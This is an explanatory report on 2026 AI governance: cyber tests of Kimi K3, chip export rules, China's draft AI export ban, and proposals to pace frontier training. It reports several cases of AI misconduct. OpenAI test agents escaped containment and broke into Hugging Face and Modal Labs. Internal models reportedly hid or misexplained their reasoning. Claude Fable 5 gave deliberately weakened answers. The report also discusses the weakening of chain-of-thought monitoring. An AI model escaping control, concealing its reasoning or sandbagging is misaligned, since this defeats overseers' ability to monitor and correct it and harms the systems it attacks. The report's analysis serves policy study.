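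CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities and published the results a week after the model's release, before Moonshot published the weights. Because a second government took part, a purely patriotic bias is less likely. The figures below come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
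|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged in AISI's April tests, which suggests a lag of about five months. But K3 also completed the whole attack once, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%, so the result shows that K3 can take over a small, poorly defended network but not how reliably.

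The evaluators called their work preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities, which an ordinary customer cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks during the tests. K3 may therefore be more useful than the best American model to an attacker who can't jailbreak that model, despite K3's lower scores.

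### Testing every capable model alike

Just Security proposes that the United States test all capable models, American and Chinese, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. Only models that passed could be sold there. Amodei also wants compulsory tests, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body to run them, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. China already requires developers to get approval before they offer a model to the Chinese public, though it checks mainly for forbidden political content.

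Such a rule would separate the two claims by treating a Chinese model and an American one the same if they were equally capable and equally open. An official who still wanted to exclude the Chinese model would have to give a reason specific to China, such as a suspected backdoor.

Applying the same tests to open and closed models would burden open-weight developers more. A company that hosts its model could pass with the help of classifiers and customer vetting. A realistic test of an open-weight model would have to assume that users had removed the safeguards, so the developer might pass only by leaving the dangerous ability out of the model. This difference reflects how people can misuse each type of model.

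The plan is weaker on enforcement. Banning a model from the American market does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and it mainly affects the legitimate businesses that Amodei said were not the problem. The test has to happen before publication, which for a Chinese model requires the Chinese government's cooperation. Amodei accepts this and thinks cooperation may be possible on biological weapons. Just Security argues instead for a neutral international agency whose results all governments would accept.

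### The US rule on overseas computing

The United States eventually restricted the computing power used to train Chinese models instead of the models themselves. American rules had long kept the most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop these rentals, and the rule took effect three days later.

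Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

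The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its work between them. It covers access through intermediaries and, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies. It also applies to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them out this way. Some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department says it will decide case by case.

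A company could stay within the threshold and train a fairly large model without a licence, but it would take a year. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 750 of them running for a year at 40% of full speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for training the largest Chinese models.

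According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot rents most of the computing power it uses for training overseas, and expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses that access completely. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late and could slip to 2027. The sources are unnamed, and a company behind schedule has reason to blame the United States. Still, the prediction is plausible for Moonshot, which a consultant quoted by VOA also counts among the developers most dependent on overseas data centres. Chan expects the gap with US models to widen at first, but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to American controls once they learn to train on Chinese chips.

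The rule applies regardless of whether a model is dangerous or its developer will publish the weights. A Chinese company needs a licence to train even a harmless translation model above the threshold, while an American company can publish a model as capable as K3 without one. That makes sense if the aim is to keep China behind, which was Amodei's main argument for chip controls. The rule may also delay dangerous open-weight models, because the strongest recent open-weight models have been Chinese, but it won't affect models already published.

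### China's draft ban on exporting attack-capable AI

On 16 October, a month before the American rule, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, mentioned AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself, and warned of the consequences if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it.

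Other advanced models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation of its performance, use, safety or another quality.

No Chinese model is thought to have crossed the first threshold, which matches the one in American state laws. The second is better suited to Chinese models because many of them are mixtures of experts, which need relatively little training compute for their size. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models exceed it. But developers can avoid it by building smaller models. Z.ai says its November model, GLM-5.4, which is built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two or three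 trillion. The top-ten condition could cover such a model, but the draft does not specify a ranking body, and rankings differ.

Technology that is already public would be exempt, including K3's published weights. The ministry promised that new open-source work would receive licences automatically after registration. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. Exporters have had to register covered technologies since the day the draft appeared, although the controls were still open for comment. ChinaTalk points out that registration gives Beijing information it can use to decide what to license.

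Chinese developers had begun to limit or review their releases before any ban took effect. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers have to pay the developer to use a model they cannot download. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the model in August.

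Removing attack material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called it a good balance of cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect". Researchers used further training to partly restore knowledge that had been left out of the biological model Evo 2, and the same might work on a model trained without attack material. Cyber ability may be even harder to leave out, because finding and repairing bugs requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

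### Why both governments restrict cyber abilities

The United States used an export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, because of what such models could do in a cyberattack. China now proposes to ban exports of AI with similar abilities. Restrictions hurt both countries, since each wants its companies to win customers abroad, and China has gained much of its influence in AI by giving models away. Their willingness to restrict models anyway is evidence that officials in both countries believe the danger is real.

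It is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. The Chinese ministry said it had consulted international practice, and its officials had watched the American dispute over Fable 5. Neither government has published a threat assessment with an estimate of how much harm the restricted abilities would cause.

The restrictions may also reflect each government's view of these models as weapons to keep from the other. An export control keeps a technology from foreigners but lets the government's own agencies use it. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats cyber abilities as strategic assets. China's export-control list has mostly protected industries that give the country leverage, such as rare earths. A government may fear criminals and also want an advantage over its rivals.

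The motive matters less for open-weight models, because a developer cannot publish weights for Chinese users only. If Beijing bans the export of an attack-capable model, the developer has to keep the weights private, as Alibaba has begun to do, or remove the ability for everyone, as Tencent has. This weakens the common argument that US restrictions are futile because a Chinese company will soon publish the same thing. How much it weakens the argument depends on how strictly China applies the ban and on whether automatic licences for open-source work become a way around it.

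## Proposals to limit the training of more capable models

Most disputes over dangerous AI concern models that developers have already trained. During 2026, many people at the leading AI companies came to think that limits should apply earlier, to the training of more capable models and the use of AI to build them. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for models helping to build better models, which then help build still better ones. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement, which no model can do yet.

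The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped a locked test environment and also broke into Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI was only testing the agents, so a rule about which models a company may sell would not have prevented the break-ins.

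Calls for a slowdown go back at least to the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal, calls for developers to pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause in that case. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models go wrong in instructive ways, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

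The main proposals of 2026 came from employees of AI companies, from Amodei, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July) | Nothing yet, but governments would prepare ways to slow automated AI development | Governments |
| Amodei's essays (September and November) | Using a new frontier model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and advancing further before meeting safety thresholds | Congress and an agency |
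| Pachocki's common limits (November) | Training past an agreed score until developers can monitor AI better | Developers together |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (September) | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until safety rules exist | Congress and a new federal department |

### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did they say when that would become necessary. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the means of slowing down together must exist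 beforehand.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a first-day count showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge and study past collapses, while the figures for AI are personal judgements.

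Mowshowitz wanted stronger wording too, but thought the vagueness had let so many people sign. A researcher could support the letter without believing a slowdown was needed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree on when to use it.

In an early September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to start pacing development together. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

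### Amodei's waiting period

In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

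Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so Amodei wants government support for the second step.

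On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. He compares this limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

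A waiting period limits how many times a year the cycle can repeat. Even if training a new model took no time, a company could complete only about six cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

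Anthropic's rule applies to newly trained models that advance the frontier and exempts safety research. Both conditions require judgement. For example, a better method for supervising a model may also make the model more useful, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a project counts as safety research. Older models can continue to help build new ones during the waiting period.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. It is hard to judge that figure without knowing how serious the issues were.

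In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that some of the other principles would have much effect. He says a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He also says that developers have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal would stop some training, at least temporarily. In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November, he asked developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects the current method to become less reliable as models improve.

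He would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". To measure perplexity, developers test a model on text they kept out of its training data. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a good model gives a high probability to the one that actually follows. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

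A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would score 0, so lower scores are better.

The middle column of this table converts Pachocki's figures into the constant probability that would produce each score, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
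|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, which he expects but cannot name |

Small differences in score separate a chatbot from a system that can do original mathematics. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. That makes it hard to choose a limit, and he does not propose a number. He expects the next abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, extrapolating from recent models.

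Perplexity has a clear advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws because it reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But unlike planned compute, perplexity is unknown until training has begun.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

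Davidmanheim (2026) made the first complaint in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointing out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores per token and would appear closer to any shared limit.

Suppose developers agree on a limit of 0.70 per token, and two models predict text equally well, each scoring 0.20 per byte (about one character of English). The first model's tokens average 4 bytes, so it scores 4 × 0.20, or 0.80 per token. The second model's tokens average 3.2 bytes, so it scores 3.2 × 0.20, or 0.64 per token. Only the second model falls below 0.70 and crosses the limit, although neither model is better than the other.

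Measuring perplexity per byte would solve this problem. OpenAI employees quickly replied that this adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answered that a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Pachocki himself had already listed four weaknesses, the first being that companies are difficult to compare. His figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, which competitors don't have, and each company trains on a different mixture of data. Hindustan Times notes that other developers' figures are not available. A shared limit would need a common test text that every developer kept out of its training data.

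His second caveat was that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, a weakness it shares with training compute.

Pachocki's third caveat, that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, is probably the most serious. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. This comparison is approximate because the graph may not fully correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

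The last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach. It must be above 0, because some of any text is unpredictable. A model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would close half of the remaining gap if the minimum were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.40. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum. Equal steps between limits would then be misleading, because they would allow unequal gains in ability.

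Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a reply to Davidmanheim that developers could also cheat, since they could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought most other measures were easier to game. Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that researchers could keep discovering better training methods while obeying the limit. If developers then lifted the limit, or a rival stole the methods, models could improve very suddenly. He would rather limit the compute available for AI research.

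### The bill to ban superintelligence

Supporters of a ban want to rule out some systems permanently or indefinitely. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety.

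Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 23 September 2026. Their summaries define superintelligence slightly differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* requires the system to exceed human performance across "most domains".

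The difference could determine whether the ban applies to existing models. A language model that equals experts on a wide range of written tests might meet the first definition but not the second. Courts would apply the bill's text, but the two summaries show how hard it is to define superintelligence precisely.

The bill also covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. Assessors cannot safely test this ability directly, so they would have to infer it from how a system performed on related tasks, as with Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel biological weapons.

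Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy advanced systems. People who evaded the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Casar says the bill would also immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of humans.

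The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. According to the article, the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by repeating his own call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei disagrees with Casar about China or about how dangerous AI is.

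### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The case for acting soon rests partly on the claim that AI is already accelerating its own development. Anthropic's published estimates had been below a sustained doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier rate in September and a later estimate of about 1.7 times.

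METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It reported on 5 November that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included the unreleased models.

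Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main reservations. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. Given these doubts, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

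Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also found that people still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

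Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable if the findings are right, but removing the evidence leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement.

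Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold of double the usual rate, but an estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval can't settle whether it has. OpenAI's evidence is weaker still. Pachocki's graph shows much faster progress in 2026, but he attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

On 24 November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that some models were too powerful to release. Some employees also thought that executives were out of touch with the dangers and would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Business Standard adds that some internal models had reportedly shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations of it.

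Axios claimed to have more than two dozen sources but did not name them, so readers cannot tell how many had seen the behaviour themselves or how widely their colleagues shared their fears. Having so many sources still makes it unlikely that the story came from a few disgruntled people, and in the July letter many employees expressed milder worries under their own names.

### The case against slowing down

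President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The strength of this argument depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size. The extra year or two he hopes to gain for safety research would use up all of it unless China slowed too, and he relies on chip controls and action against distillation to slow China. Bessent's argument does not apply to a slowdown that China joins, but China's state-run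 Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the fears a distraction and did not think they justified regulation. He said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that developers already face enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage. Nvidia sells the chips used in training, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. His argument about liability works better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

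Others accuse Amodei of wanting to slow his rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei never explains how to control the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over AI (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Some read the September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing in November.

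The charge is more plausible for audits and risk reports, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. A ceiling on perplexity would stop the leading developers first and let the others catch up. Amodei's waiting period would also mainly restrict frontier companies. Anthropic's restraint put it at a competitive disadvantage, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

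A company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, so it loses sales but not necessarily its lead. The models METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. A waiting period before research use would address this, so it matters whether that period is 14 days or 90.

### Keeping AI research from spreading

At release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models, a restriction that *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls controversial. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* objects to a private company having so much control over an important technology, but concedes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would also have drawbacks.

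This restriction supports the complaint about rivals more than the waiting period does, because Anthropic's own researchers continued to use Claude to build AI, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. The best defence of the restriction is that help with AI research could speed up developers who take fewer precautions. Weakened answers are also harder to accept than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

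A government could try to stop such research from spreading by classifying it, as the United States does with research on nuclear weapons. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would allow this. Scher works at MIRI, as Soares does. Mark and Scher have doubts about classification even though they both favour restrictions on dangerous AI.

The First Amendment is the main obstacle to these proposals. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that his code was a form of speech. Mark and Scher infer from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. The Supreme Court has never settled the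 question.

Courts would treat a government ban on publishing AI research as a "classic prior restraint", which stops speech before anyone hears it. They presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on more efficient training might contribute to a dangerous model in a year or two, but the government would struggle to show that the threat was immediate.

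According to Mark and Scher, requiring approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend in court, because courts accept some licensing systems with proper procedures. Congress would first have to pass a law giving an agency this power, and the agency might then write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

The Atomic Energy Act is the closest precedent for legally requiring research to be kept secret, since it can cover nuclear findings made outside the government. Courts have rarely tested whether it is constitutional, partly because a public trial could reveal the secrets at issue. Scientists can also withhold results voluntarily, as physicists in the United States did in about 1940 with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

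Limits on training raise fewer free-speech problems than limits on publishing research, because they restrict what a company does with its computers.
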